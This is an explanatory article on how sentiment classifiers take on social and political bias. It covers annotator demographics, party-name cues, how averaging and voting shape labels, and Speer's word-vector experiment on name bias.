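# Social and political bias that sentiment classifiers inherit from annotated training data

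## How sentiment classifiers learn from labelled text, and what counts as bias

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text by how positive or negative it is. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this by estimating valence, the position of a text or word on a scale from negative to positive. An emotion classifier uses finer categories, and either identifies the emotions a text expresses, such as anger, joy or fear, or scores the strength of each. Both usually work from the words alone, without the writer's face, voice or history.

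Social scientists use such scores, among other things, to follow public mood after terrorist attacks and during pandemics, and to test whether negative headlines draw more readers (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025, *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science*). Firms run classifiers over customer feedback and social media. Some traders feed the scores to stock-trading programs, with mixed results. *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 ConceptNet tutorial by the developer Robyn Speer, mentions bots that buy shares in Berkshire Hathaway when the actress Anne Hathaway gets a good film review. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) describes uses in health care, such as research on depression and loneliness, and tools that help patients record their moods for a clinician.

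VADER, a free sentiment program, scores text on a scale from −1 to 1. In the *Python Code Example* in its manual, "The book was good." scores 0.4404. Users who want a category instead of a number have to choose where "positive" begins, and their choices differ. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, counted scores of 0.05 and above as positive. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), which applied VADER to posts from online health communities, treated scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, so a post scoring 0.07 would be neutral in that study but positive in the other.

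### Three families of tools

VADER is a lexicon-based tool that adds up fixed scores for single words instead of learning from labelled texts, but people still supplied those scores. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, gathered more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and slang terms and paid ten people to rate each one from −4 to +4. They dropped every item whose average was zero or whose ratings varied too much, which left about 7,500. "Good" scores 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the scores, adjusting for negation, capitals, exclamation marks and words like "very", and then scales the sum *x* to between −1 and 1 by computing *x*/√(*x*² + 15). In "The book was good." only "good" counts, so *x* is 1.9 and the result is 0.4404. In "At least it isn't a horrible book." the negation multiplies −2.5 by −0.74, which gives 1.85 and a final score of 0.431.

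Anyone can open the word list and see why a text got its score, but a fixed list ignores context. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that "high" is good news about revenue and bad news about blood pressure, yet a list gives it the same value in both cases. The effect can be large. On 588 news articles, *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) found that the word lists put most articles into the neutral class, regardless of how human readers had judged them. Transformer models, neural networks that take word order and context into account, recovered all three classes.

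Most such models belong to the second family, classifiers trained on labelled texts. The developer collects examples, typically more than a thousand, each with a label such as "positive" or "negative". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the model uses those numbers to classify unlabelled texts. No one writes the rules, and anything in the examples that tends to occur with a label can become a cue for it, including names, countries and spellings as well as words like "good".

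Current sentiment classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, which has learned from large amounts of unlabelled text which words occur in which contexts. A widely downloaded example, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, is a small pretrained model that then learned sentiment from labelled sentences in film reviews. It assigns the right label to 91.3% of its test sentences. Such a model learns associations from both the unlabelled text and the labels, and a skewed score alone does not show which of them caused the skew.

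The third family is large language models that follow an instruction. Smirnov and colleagues asked theirs to label each post negative, neutral or positive and to return the label in a fixed format. Users can classify text this way without labelled examples, although including a few dozen in the prompt may help. Feuerriegel and colleagues rate these models as typically the most accurate of the three families and the hardest to interpret, and they warn that results can change with the wording of the instruction. Users still need human labels to measure the model's accuracy.

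All of these families are still in use. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compared VADER and a financial word list with FinBERT, a model specialised in financial text, and with general models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

### Where the labels come from

Annotators, people whom researchers pay or ask to label texts for training or testing a model, do much of the labelling. Several annotators usually label each text, and the researchers average their answers or take a majority vote. The model then learns from the aggregated label, which does not show where the annotators disagreed. Annotators with different backgrounds and opinions do disagree, so the labels depend partly on who the annotators are.

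Annotation is slow and costs money, so many developers instead use automatic labels, which come from signals already in the data. For example, they label a tweet positive if it has a smiling emoticon, or a review positive if it has five stars. Writers can also self-label their text by saying how they felt. On TalkLife, a platform where people share their emotional experiences, every post has a mood tag that its writer chose.

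Different sources of labels measure different things. Mohammad distinguishes what a person feels, what that person tries to convey, and what a reader thinks the person feels. Labels from outside annotators usually capture the reader's perception, and a majority vote captures the perception of the largest group of readers. A hashtag such as #sad captures what the writer chose to convey, which may differ from what the writer felt.

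How closely readers' labels match what writers meant depends on the task. Film ratings are fairly easy to guess. *The Rating Game* (Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy, 2015) had annotators guess, from the text alone, the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. The averaged guesses missed by 0.96 points, and slightly more than 5% of them were off by more than two. Specific emotions are far harder. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions (or none) each post expressed. Against the writers' own labels, outside annotators reached an F1 score of about 0.3 and large language models reached 0.40. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a labeller finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones.) In customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found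 an agreement of about 0.21 between participants' reports of their own emotions and annotators' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts that combined text and images. The writers had labelled the same posts. The readers' labels matched one another better (F1 of 0.57) than they matched the writer's (0.47). A majority vote raised the match with the writer only to 0.48. Voting cancels mistakes that readers make independently, so the small gain suggests that the readers were largely making the same mistakes.

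Models can also easily learn mistakes that annotators share. When Borgholt and colleagues trained a simple model on the reviewers' own ratings, its predictions of those ratings were off by 1.66 points on average. When they trained it on the annotators' guesses instead and tested it on the reviewers' ratings, the average error was 1.60. The annotators' labels followed the text more consistently, so they were slightly better training data, even for predicting the reviewers' ratings. Presumably the same consistency would help a model learn any leaning the annotators shared.

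The right label depends on the use. A firm that wants to know how its announcement comes across needs readers' perceptions, while a mental-health service needs to know what a person feels, for which annotators' labels are a weak substitute. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against people's reports of their own emotions. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.3 for valence and about zero for activation, meaning how calm or stirred up a person is. The valence figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people spoke about something personally significant.

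### Two kinds of bias

A sentiment classifier is biased about the people a text mentions if changing only their name or group changes its score. Speer's tutorial built a small sentiment classifier from standard parts, and Loukides (2018), in *What we learn from AI's biases*, reports that it scored "Let's go get Mexican food" much lower than the same sentence with "Italian". It also rated names associated with minorities as more negative than European ones. This bias probably did not come from annotators, because the labels came from a list of opinion words, and the links between those words and the names or cuisines came from word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words computed from large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers look for this kind of bias with paired-sentence tests, which compare a classifier's scores for two sentences that differ only in a name or group word.

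Bias by author is a difference in error rates between groups of writers, whether or not the texts mention any group. Smirnov and colleagues ran classifiers on about 1.7 million TalkLife posts and compared the results with the writers' mood tags. The classifiers made more errors on posts by men than on posts by women, although the writer's gender was not part of the input.

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) defines counterfactual fairness as a classifier's output staying the same when one group is replaced with another in the text, and group fairness as some statistic, such as accuracy, being equal across groups. Bias toward the person a text mentions violates counterfactual fairness, and bias based on who wrote the text violates group fairness.

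A system can have either bias without the other. VADER's word list has no values for first names unless they are also sentiment words, such as Joy, so replacing Emily with Lakisha does not change the score. In the TalkLife study, however, VADER was more likely to give men's posts than women's the opposite sign to the one their writers had chosen.

Conversely, a classifier can be biased against a name without having different error rates for different groups of writers. Suppose a classifier gives a lower score to every text containing the name Jamal. If 20 in every 1,000 posts by men and by women mention a Jamal, and the lower score turns half of those from right to wrong, the error rate rises by one percentage point for both sexes. Comparing men with women would not reveal the bias, but swapping the name in a single text would. Each bias can also contribute to the other. If 60 in every 1,000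 posts by Black writers mention a Jamal and only 10 in every 1,000 by white writers do, the same lower score reduces accuracy by 3 percentage points for Black writers and half a point for white writers.

### When a difference in score is an error

Some differences are plainly errors. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman tried the DistilBERT model on kinds of food, and it rated barbecue negative with a score of 0.984. Liberman objected that sentiment analysis is supposed to estimate the valence the writer intended, and someone who proposes going out for barbecue is not complaining. In a starker case from the model's own documentation, "This film was filmed in France" gets a 0.89 probability of being positive, but the same sentence with Afghanistan in place of France gets 0.08. The model has no neutral label, so it has to favour positive or negative, but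 nothing in the sentence justifies opposite results for the two countries.

Other swaps change what the text says. "He is the Mandela of our town" is praise and "He is the Madoff of our town" is an accusation, so a good classifier should score them differently. Swapping group words can also change the meaning. "They finally let women vote" expresses relief at the end of an injustice, but the writer's meaning becomes unclear if "women" is replaced with "men". *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), a study of people who build classifiers for toxic comments, recommends a separate measure for asymmetrical cases like this, where a sentence refers to a stereotype about one group but is harmless about another. A fair test of names therefore needs sentences in which the name carries no information of its own.

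Bias is harder to judge when the reviewers in the training data really did give lower ratings to films from a certain country. A classifier that lowers its score whenever the country is mentioned will then predict unseen ratings from similar reviewers slightly better, but it will still be wrong about a sentence that mentions the country without expressing an opinion. Someone who only wants to predict ratings might accept that error. A researcher who wants to know whether newspapers write more harshly about Mexicans than about Italians cannot, because part of the measured difference would come from the classifier.

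A classifier is biased by author if its errors differ between groups of writers. A gap in average scores is not enough to show this, since one group may have written happier posts. What counts as an error also depends on the labels. If annotators misjudge men's posts and similar annotators label the test set, a model that has learned their misjudgement will still score well on it. Smirnov and colleagues therefore used labels that writers gave their own posts. Even with these labels, a gap in errors may come partly from the texts. Men may put less of what they feel into words, and if so, even a perfect reader would miss more of it. Whatever the cause, a support service that relies on the scores would overlook more distressed men.

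## How annotators' backgrounds and opinions change their labels

Hiring more annotators does not remove a leaning that most of the annotator pool shares, and the pools on paid annotation sites differ from the general public. For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022), Ding, You and colleagues first recruited Americans on the website Prolific without quotas. Women supplied 79% of the labels and people aged 30 or younger supplied 85%, although about half of Americans are female and about 40% are under 30. That skew affects the labels only if young women judge sentiment differently from other people.

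### Relabelling 500 video clips

Ding and colleagues tested this on MOSEI, a collection of YouTube clips, about seven seconds long, of people talking to the camera. Three annotators had originally rated each clip. The researchers drew 500 clips at random and prepared each in four forms: the transcript, the picture, the sound, and all three together. More than 1,000 new annotators each rated 30 of the resulting 2,000 items on a scale from −3 to 3, which gave about 15 ratings per item. The researchers asked the annotators to judge the speaker's attitude and leave out their own opinions. Halfway through, they began specifically recruiting people who were over 30, not female or not white. They discarded incomplete and rushed work and kept 886 annotators.

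Older annotators gave slightly more positive ratings, by 0.0045 points per year of age. Gender made a difference of 0.066 points, and ethnicity on its own made no significant difference. These results were similar whether annotators read, watched or listened. The effects are small. Two annotators 40 years apart in age would differ by 0.18 points on average, on a scale where neighbouring answers are one point apart. Increasing a pool's average age from 25 to 45 would raise its average label by 0.09 points.

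The study's headline figure looks much larger, with accuracy differing by more than 4.5 percentage points depending on whose labels count as correct. Ding and colleagues sorted the annotators into 16 groups by age and gender and averaged the ratings within each group. They then used a program to search for the mixes of groups whose labels were closest to and furthest from the original MOSEI labels. They tested three models trained on the original labels against each mix. The table gives the percentage of clips that each model correctly labeled positive or negative.

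| Labels used for grading | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MOSEI annotators | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| New annotators, mix closest to the original labels | 77.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| New annotators, weighted to match the US population | 77.0 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| New annotators, women only | 76.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| New annotators, everyone except women | 73.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 |
| New annotators, mix furthest from the original labels | 72.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |

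MulT, the oldest of the three models, loses 4.9 points between the closest and the furthest mix, which is at most about 25 clips.

Only the test labels changed in this experiment. The models had finished training before the new annotators' ratings came in, and their outputs stayed the same. The result therefore shows that a model's measured accuracy depends on who labelled the test set, but not that any model inherited a bias from its annotators. Testing for inherited bias requires training the same model on labels from different groups of people and comparing how the resulting models behave.

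Ding and colleagues conclude that the newer models had picked up patterns peculiar to the original annotators, because those models lost more when the labels changed. MAG-XLNet beats MulT by 7 points on the original labels but trails it by 1.6 points on labels weighted to match the US population. They may be right, but the annotators' age and gender explain little of the loss. MAG-XLNet loses 9.5 points between the original labels and the closest mix of new ones, and another 3.7 between that mix and the furthest one. Most of its loss therefore comes from replacing the original annotators with new ones, who worked on a different site and without the original training videos.

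The furthest mix is a worst case that no developer would recruit. Moving from the closest mix to one that matches the US population loses between 0 and 1.2 points. Some of the gap between groups is probably noise. Women supplied roughly eleven ratings per clip, and everyone else supplied roughly four, or about 27% of the total. An average of four ratings varies more by chance than an average of eleven, so the smaller group's averages would match the original labels less well even if everyone perceived the clips the same way.

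### Men and women across four datasets

Most published datasets cannot be used to test whether men and women label differently, because nobody recorded who the annotators were. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) asked the creators of 23 datasets for this information. Sixteen replied, and most had not collected it. The researchers ended up with four datasets that recorded gender and kept each annotator's answers separate.

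Mark Díaz and colleagues built a sentiment dataset to study age bias. It has 14,071 texts: tweets containing "young" or "old" for training a model, and blog posts about ageing for testing it. The 1,481 annotators (744 women, 736 men and one nonbinary person) rated the texts on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and reported their gender, age, race and other details. Each text has 4.2 labels on average, for a total of almost 60,000, or about 40 per annotator. Because the dataset includes each annotator's labels, researchers can compare groups of annotators or aggregate the labels from only some of them. However, each text has so few labels that some were labelled by only one gender.

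The other datasets cover how similar two words are, how committed a speaker is to a claim, and which emotions 1,000 news headlines express. In each one, Biester and colleagues measured how far the spread of men's labels differed from the spread of women's. They then ran a permutation test to see whether a gap of that size could arise by chance, shuffling the genders among the annotators at random and measuring the gap again, up to 10,000 times. If shuffled genders often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap probably has nothing to do with gender. Shuffling whole annotators instead of single labels matters because one unusual man who labels hundreds of texts can make men as a group look different, and he will do the same to whichever group the shuffle puts him in.

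The headlines show why this is needed. Charts of the ratings suggested that, for one emotion after another, men more often gave scores near zero, meaning that they saw no emotion. But only three men and three women had rated the headlines, and the test indicated that one or two unusual people could have produced the pattern. This null result is weak evidence either way, because six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme split would occur by chance one time in ten.

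Biester and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's labels in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, on age-related sentiment, men more often chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative", and women more often chose neutral or the extremes (p = 0.02 after correction for the number of tests). This result needs confirmation because they decided which labels to compare after looking at the chart, which makes a low p-value easier to get. The difference is also mainly in how strongly people answer, so a developer who merges the five labels into positive and negative would erase the difference between a man's "somewhat positive" and a woman's "very positive".

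In a second analysis, Biester and colleagues tested whether people agree more with annotators of their own gender. They compared each annotator's labels with the combined labels of everyone else, of others of the same gender, and of the opposite gender. No comparison between men and women was significant in any dataset. Annotators tended to agree more with the combined labels of everyone else than with those of their own gender alone, presumably because averaging over more people removes more noise.

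The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ding and colleagues found a gender difference of 0.066 points on a seven-point scale. A difference that small is easy to miss in a dataset of ordinary size and would rarely change a label from positive to negative.

### Party names and political opinions

Political texts leave annotators more room to draw on their existing beliefs. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten annotators the same 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked them to judge whether each was for or against immigration. The researchers randomly labeled the statements as coming from the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party, or the radical-right Freedom Party, or gave no party name, so any difference in judgments between parties had to come from the name.

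The names of the two mainstream parties had no effect, but the Greens' name pushed judgements towards "for" (coefficient 0.63) and the Freedom Party's name pushed them towards "against" (−0.46). The abstract describes the Freedom Party's effect the other way round, but the coefficients in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's online appendix clearly show this direction. The effects are large for borderline statements. If an annotator would call a statement pro-immigration half the time when no party is named, the chance rises to about 74% with the Greens' name and falls to about 32% with the Freedom Party's name. A statement that would get that label 98% of the time with no party named still gets it about 94% of the time with the Freedom Party's name.

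Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that annotators rely on party names when a statement is ambiguous. But their model does not show that party names have a reliably stronger effect on ambiguous statements than on clear ones. An effect of the same size changes more labels when a statement can be read either way, as with "Immigration will be clearly regulated", one of the 200 statements.

This experiment examined annotators' beliefs about the parties and did not compare annotators with different political views. Left-wing and right-wing Austrians both know where the Freedom Party stands on immigration, so a politically balanced pool of annotators could still produce the same lean.

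van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway*, did test annotators' own politics. They ran a preregistered experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and repeated it with 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, against, or taking no position. Some statements were explicit, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult." Others were vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders." For half of the participants, an "X" replaced the party's name. The researchers then measured how far each participant stood from the party on a left–right scale.

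Almost all annotators gave the right answer on explicit statements. Across the whole experiment, their distance from the party on the left–right scale made practically no difference. The result was the same when the researchers used annotators' votes or their views on the issue instead.

For vague statements, the results depended on the country and on what counted as correct. Under a strict rule, the right answer was "no position", and Dutch participants far from the party were about ten percentage points less likely to get it wrong than those close to it. Under a lenient rule that also accepted a reasonable guess at the party's position, Americans far from the party did about five points worse. The effect of political knowledge also varied by country, as people who knew more about politics tended to give more correct answers in the Netherlands and fewer in the United States.

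Hiding the party's name had a clearer effect. In an unplanned analysis, van der Velden and colleagues found that it raised the share of correct answers to vague statements by 15 points. The share of people who read a position into those statements fell from 85% to 80%. But hiding the name did not reduce differences between participants close to the party and those far from it. This fits the Austrian result: the party's name affects annotators of all political leanings.

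Other work does find differences between political camps. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), by Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues, covers a range of labelling tasks on images from the United States and texts from the Netherlands. In both, labels differed significantly by annotators' gender and political identity. The researchers recommend recording these traits for every task, then correcting the labels for them, weighting the annotators to match the population of interest, or modelling each group separately.

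Party membership is a rough proxy for opinion. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) measured how closely disagreement among American annotators followed party lines. Independents agreed most, both with one another and with the other groups. Democrats agreed least with people outside their group, and Republicans agreed least with one another. A developer who adds a few Republicans to a pool for balance may therefore get quite different labels depending on which ones sign up.

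None of these political experiments used sentiment labels, and deciding whether a party favours immigration is a different task from deciding whether a sentence is positive. But an annotator who has to rate a vague tweet about a politician also has to guess what it means, and may well rely on what they know or feel about that politician.

### Offensive language and individual differences

The largest studies of annotators' backgrounds deal with offensive language, since a text may insult some annotators and not others. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks: rating how offensive a comment is, rating how polite an email is, rewriting text to be more polite, and answering questions. They found that background influenced the answers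 in all four. The clearest differences described in the University of Michigan School of Information's summary, *Building reliable AI models requires understanding people behind datasets*, are in the offensiveness ratings. Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than every other racial group did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Education made no significant difference.

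In the conclusion of *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter*, Pei and Jurgens argue that group differences on the more subjective tasks reflect different but valid views rather than mistakes. That seems right for offensiveness, since how offensive a joke is may depend entirely on how people take it. It is less clear for sentiment, because the writer usually meant something in particular.

A reanalysis has since cast doubt on how much these traits explain by themselves. In *Who and What*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied four datasets of hate speech and other harmful language, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. They put up to 19 annotator traits and attitudes into one statistical model, along with a selection from more than 300 text features, such as the number of slurs or word length. They also included combinations of these variables to test, for instance, whether age matters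 more when a text contains a slur.

Their model gives every annotator a personal baseline because some people are stricter than others. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for differences between texts but not between individual annotators. The omission matters because the offensiveness data, after cleaning, hold 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, or about 50 each. If three unusually strict annotators are over 60, a model without personal baselines counts their roughly 150 ratings as separate pieces of evidence about older people, rather than as evidence from three people.

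After Maurer and colleagues made this change, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own in POPQUORN. Five of the seven remaining effects came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful or negative words. The other two combined a trait with a text feature. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women reacted differently to texts that named people.

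In a second dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, again no annotator trait mattered on its own, and 11 of the 15 remaining effects were features of the texts. But the effect of age depended on politics. Older annotators gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones among conservatives, and higher ratings among liberals. An analysis of age alone could show no effect because it would average these opposite patterns.

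In the third dataset, which drew annotators from many countries, Maurer and colleagues split more than 4,000 annotators into two random halves with a similar make-up and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. One of these was the effect of a moral attitude, how much a person cares about protecting others from harm. The effects that appeared in only one half might have looked solid to anyone who had collected only that half of the data.

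In the fourth dataset, annotators also answered questions about each comment, such as whether it should be removed, and their answers predicted toxicity ratings better than any demographic trait did. This result is not very informative, because wanting a comment removed is nearly the same judgement as calling it toxic.

These results do not prove that traits have no effect of their own. Maurer and colleagues chose a method, which they call conservative, that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could hide a real but modest difference between Black and white annotators. The finding that a trait's effect depends on the text has stronger support, because older studies found similar patterns. Maurer and colleagues cite work by Maarten Sap and others in which more politically conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but posts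 in African American English as more toxic.

In the sentiment ratings from Ding and colleagues, annotators of the same gender, ethnicity or age group agreed with one another little more than annotators in the whole pool did. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the whole pool scored 0.45 on the transcripts. Women scored 0.48 among themselves and everyone else 0.38, while white annotators scored 0.46 and the others 0.44. The four age groups ranged from 0.39 to 0.47. If these traits caused much of the disagreement, agreement within groups would be far higher than in the whole pool. This rough check therefore suggests that most of the disagreement about sentiment is between people of the same gender, ethnicity or age.

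For everyday texts such as reviews and video monologues, age and gender shift sentiment labels by less than a fifth of a step on the scale, and no study here found an effect of ethnicity alone. Differences large enough to flip a label appear when a text is vague or involves a group, a party or an insult, and they depend on the annotator's beliefs as well as background. These cases also affect a classifier more than their number suggests. If a pool of annotators rates every text 0.09 points too low, a developer can correct the error by moving the threshold between negative and positive. That correction does not work when annotators mark down only texts that name a certain party, because the party's name becomes a cue for a negative label.

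## How a lean in the labels becomes a lean in the model

Annotators' opinions reach a classifier only through their labels, so a lean affects the model only if it forms a pattern that training can pick up. Some leans form such a pattern, while others cancel out.

### A label in three parts

Suppose annotators rate texts from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), and some of the texts mention a politician called Novak. Each rating is then the sum of three parts:

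label = sentiment of the words + shift if the text names Novak + noise

The sentiment of the words is the rating the text would get if the name meant nothing to the annotator. The shift is the number of points the annotator adds or subtracts because of Novak. Noise is everything else, such as slips and tiredness, and it averages to zero over many labels.

Training typically minimises the squared difference between the model's outputs and the labels, so the best output for texts that look alike to the model is the average of their labels. If annotators rate sentences about Novak 6 points too low on average, their labels for "Novak spoke to reporters on Tuesday" will average 44 instead of a neutral 50. Labels for the same sentence about an unknown person will average 50. Only the name differs, so the model reduces its error by attaching −6 to the name. It cannot attach noise to a word in this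 way, because no word predicts which labels will be too high or too low. A large model can memorise the noise in its training texts, but doing so does not improve its predictions on new ones.

Buying more labels from the same pool of annotators reduces only the noise. If single labels vary by about 20 points, an estimate of the shift from 100 labels on texts about Novak is typically off by 2 points (20/√100), and an estimate from 10,000 labels is typically off by 0.2. The shift itself stays at −6, so with more labels the model learns the pool's lean more precisely.

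Real models copy the shift less exactly. If Novak appears in only a few training texts, many training procedures keep the weight on the name close to zero. If texts about Novak usually mention taxes too, the model may attribute part of the shift to the word "taxes". Pretrained models also represent similar names in similar ways, so some of the shift may spread to politicians who appear in none of the annotated texts.

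Researchers have estimated such shifts from real labels. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that annotators in the same demographic group share a shift, and estimates it together with the true labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) studies labels for the moral content of texts and estimates a separate tendency for each annotator and category. One annotator leaned towards the label "care" and away from "harm", while another tended to find neither.

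As with hate speech, the text usually affects the label more than who the annotator is. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found this for sexism labels on tweets, although the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) studied toxicity, which, like sexism, is a different labelling task from sentiment. It traced part of the polarisation in labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tested.

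Working conditions may also shift the labels. *Whose Ground Truth?*, a literature survey by Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), reports that workers who receive unclear instructions tend to guess what the client wants instead of asking. They have reason to be careful, since 94% of crowdworkers in one of the surveyed studies had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. If many workers guess the same way, their guesses shift the labels in one direction, and hiring more workers under the same conditions will not remove that shift.

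### What averaging and voting do to a divided pool

The labels can lean even when annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators mark texts about Novak 10 points down and 20% mark them 10 points up. The average label is then 6 points too low (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × 10). If a developer uses the median instead, hiring more annotators from the same pool to label each text makes the lean worse. Leaving noise aside, the median of three labels per text is 7.9 points too low on average, and the median of five is 8.8 too low. In a large sample, the median is 10 points too low because most annotators are 10 points down, and the minority's labels have no effect.

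Majority voting has the same effect on yes-or-no labels. If annotators would call a neutral sentence negative half the time, and Novak's name raises each annotator's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points, to 60%, then a majority of five will call it negative 68% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. A classifier trained on the five-annotator labels may learn that 68% of such sentences are negative. If it always outputs the more likely label, it will mark all of them negative.

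Voting can also remove a lean. If the name raises each annotator's chance of choosing "negative" from 10% to 20%, the chance that a majority of five chooses it rises from 0.9% to only 5.8%, and the classifier's answer does not change. The risk is greatest for sentences that annotators could judge either way. Labels changed most on such sentences in the Austrian experiment with party names.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. For sentiment, they used Díaz's dataset on ageing, which had 1,481 annotators, and reduced its five-point scale to positive or negative. They then compared each annotator's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was very low for more than 450 annotators,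 about a third of the pool. Among the emotion labels, the majority represented most annotators about equally well on joy, but on disgust its kappa with 27 of the 82 annotators was below 0.3.

A low score does not prove that an annotator leans. Each person labelled only about 40 texts, so a few slips can lower the score considerably. Kappa also does not show which way an annotator leans, so someone who rates texts about old people too harshly could get the same score as someone who rates them too kindly.

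Average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference (p = 0.03). This difference is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or by politics, with averages of 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals.

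The test behind the racial difference also has too many degrees of freedom. With one score per annotator and three racial groups, it can have at most 1,478 (1,481 minus 3), but Prabhakaran and colleagues report 2,387 without explaining why. If the extra scores are repeats of the same annotators, a correct count would lower the test statistic from 3.77 to about 2.3 and raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.10, which is no longer significant. The racial gap in agreement therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

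### Routes that bypass the annotators

A classifier can put a negative weight on a name even if every annotator is fair. Suppose 70% of the training texts about Novak are hostile, compared with 50% of the other texts, and the annotators label all of them correctly. For a sentence about Novak with no clear sentiment words, the model's best estimate from the training data is a 70% chance of "negative". The developer would need different texts to fix this, because new annotators would give the same correct labels.

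The way researchers collect texts can link a topic to a label. Abuse is rare, so many researchers search for it by topic or keyword instead of sampling at random, and the topic then becomes a cue for abuse. *Detection of abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that classifiers scored much lower in realistic settings with less of this bias, and that the problem was worst for datasets built by targeted searches. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh built datasets of left-wing, right-wing and neutral texts and found that political bias in the data made hate speech classifiers perform worse. Both studies concern abusive language, but sentiment datasets are also often built by searching for a name or topic.

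Automatic labels can be skewed even though no annotator assigned them. If diners give a Mexican restaurant three stars but describe the meal as warmly as they would a four-star Italian one, a model trained on star ratings will learn to mark down the word "Mexican". A model trained on emoticons may learn to score posts about Novak too positively if Novak's opponents often use smileys ironically.

The remaining route is pretraining, since those texts have their own political mix. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) matched documents in three large collections to news outlets with a known leaning, and found that between 80% and 86% of the politically slanted matches came from left-leaning outlets. Part of that imbalance comes from the list of outlets, since 74 of the 94 lean left. The count also does not show which politicians a model will associate with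 unpleasant words.

### Speer's experiment with word vectors

Speer's ConceptNet tutorial, whose classifier scored Mexican food below Italian, isolates the pretraining route unusually well because its only labels came from a list of opinion words. Some of those labels are debatable ("ambitious" is positive and "audacious" is negative), but nobody labelled any sentences about a person or group. The tutorial used GloVe word embeddings (also called word vectors), a ready-made set computed from web pages. GloVe represents each word as 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers.

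The classifier learned weights for the 300 numbers that separate the positive words from the negative ones. It correctly classified 95% of the listed words that Speer had held back for testing. The same weights give a score to any other word that has a vector, including names. A name that shares contexts with unpleasant words gets a low score, even though no annotator rated it. The program scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

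"My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47, where zero means that positive and negative are equally likely. Because each score is an average over four words and only the name differs, the difference between the names themselves is four times as large, about 10.8 points. That is roughly the difference between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). Adding 800 neutral words to the training data made little difference.

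Speer then replaced the vectors but kept the labels and the training procedure. For each set, Speer used an F-value to compare the scores of names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people. The F-value is the variation between the four groups divided by the variation within them, and it is close to 1 when the groups do not differ.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on held-back words (%) | F-value for names |
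|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3 | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch (adjusted to reduce bias) | 97.5 | 3.8 |

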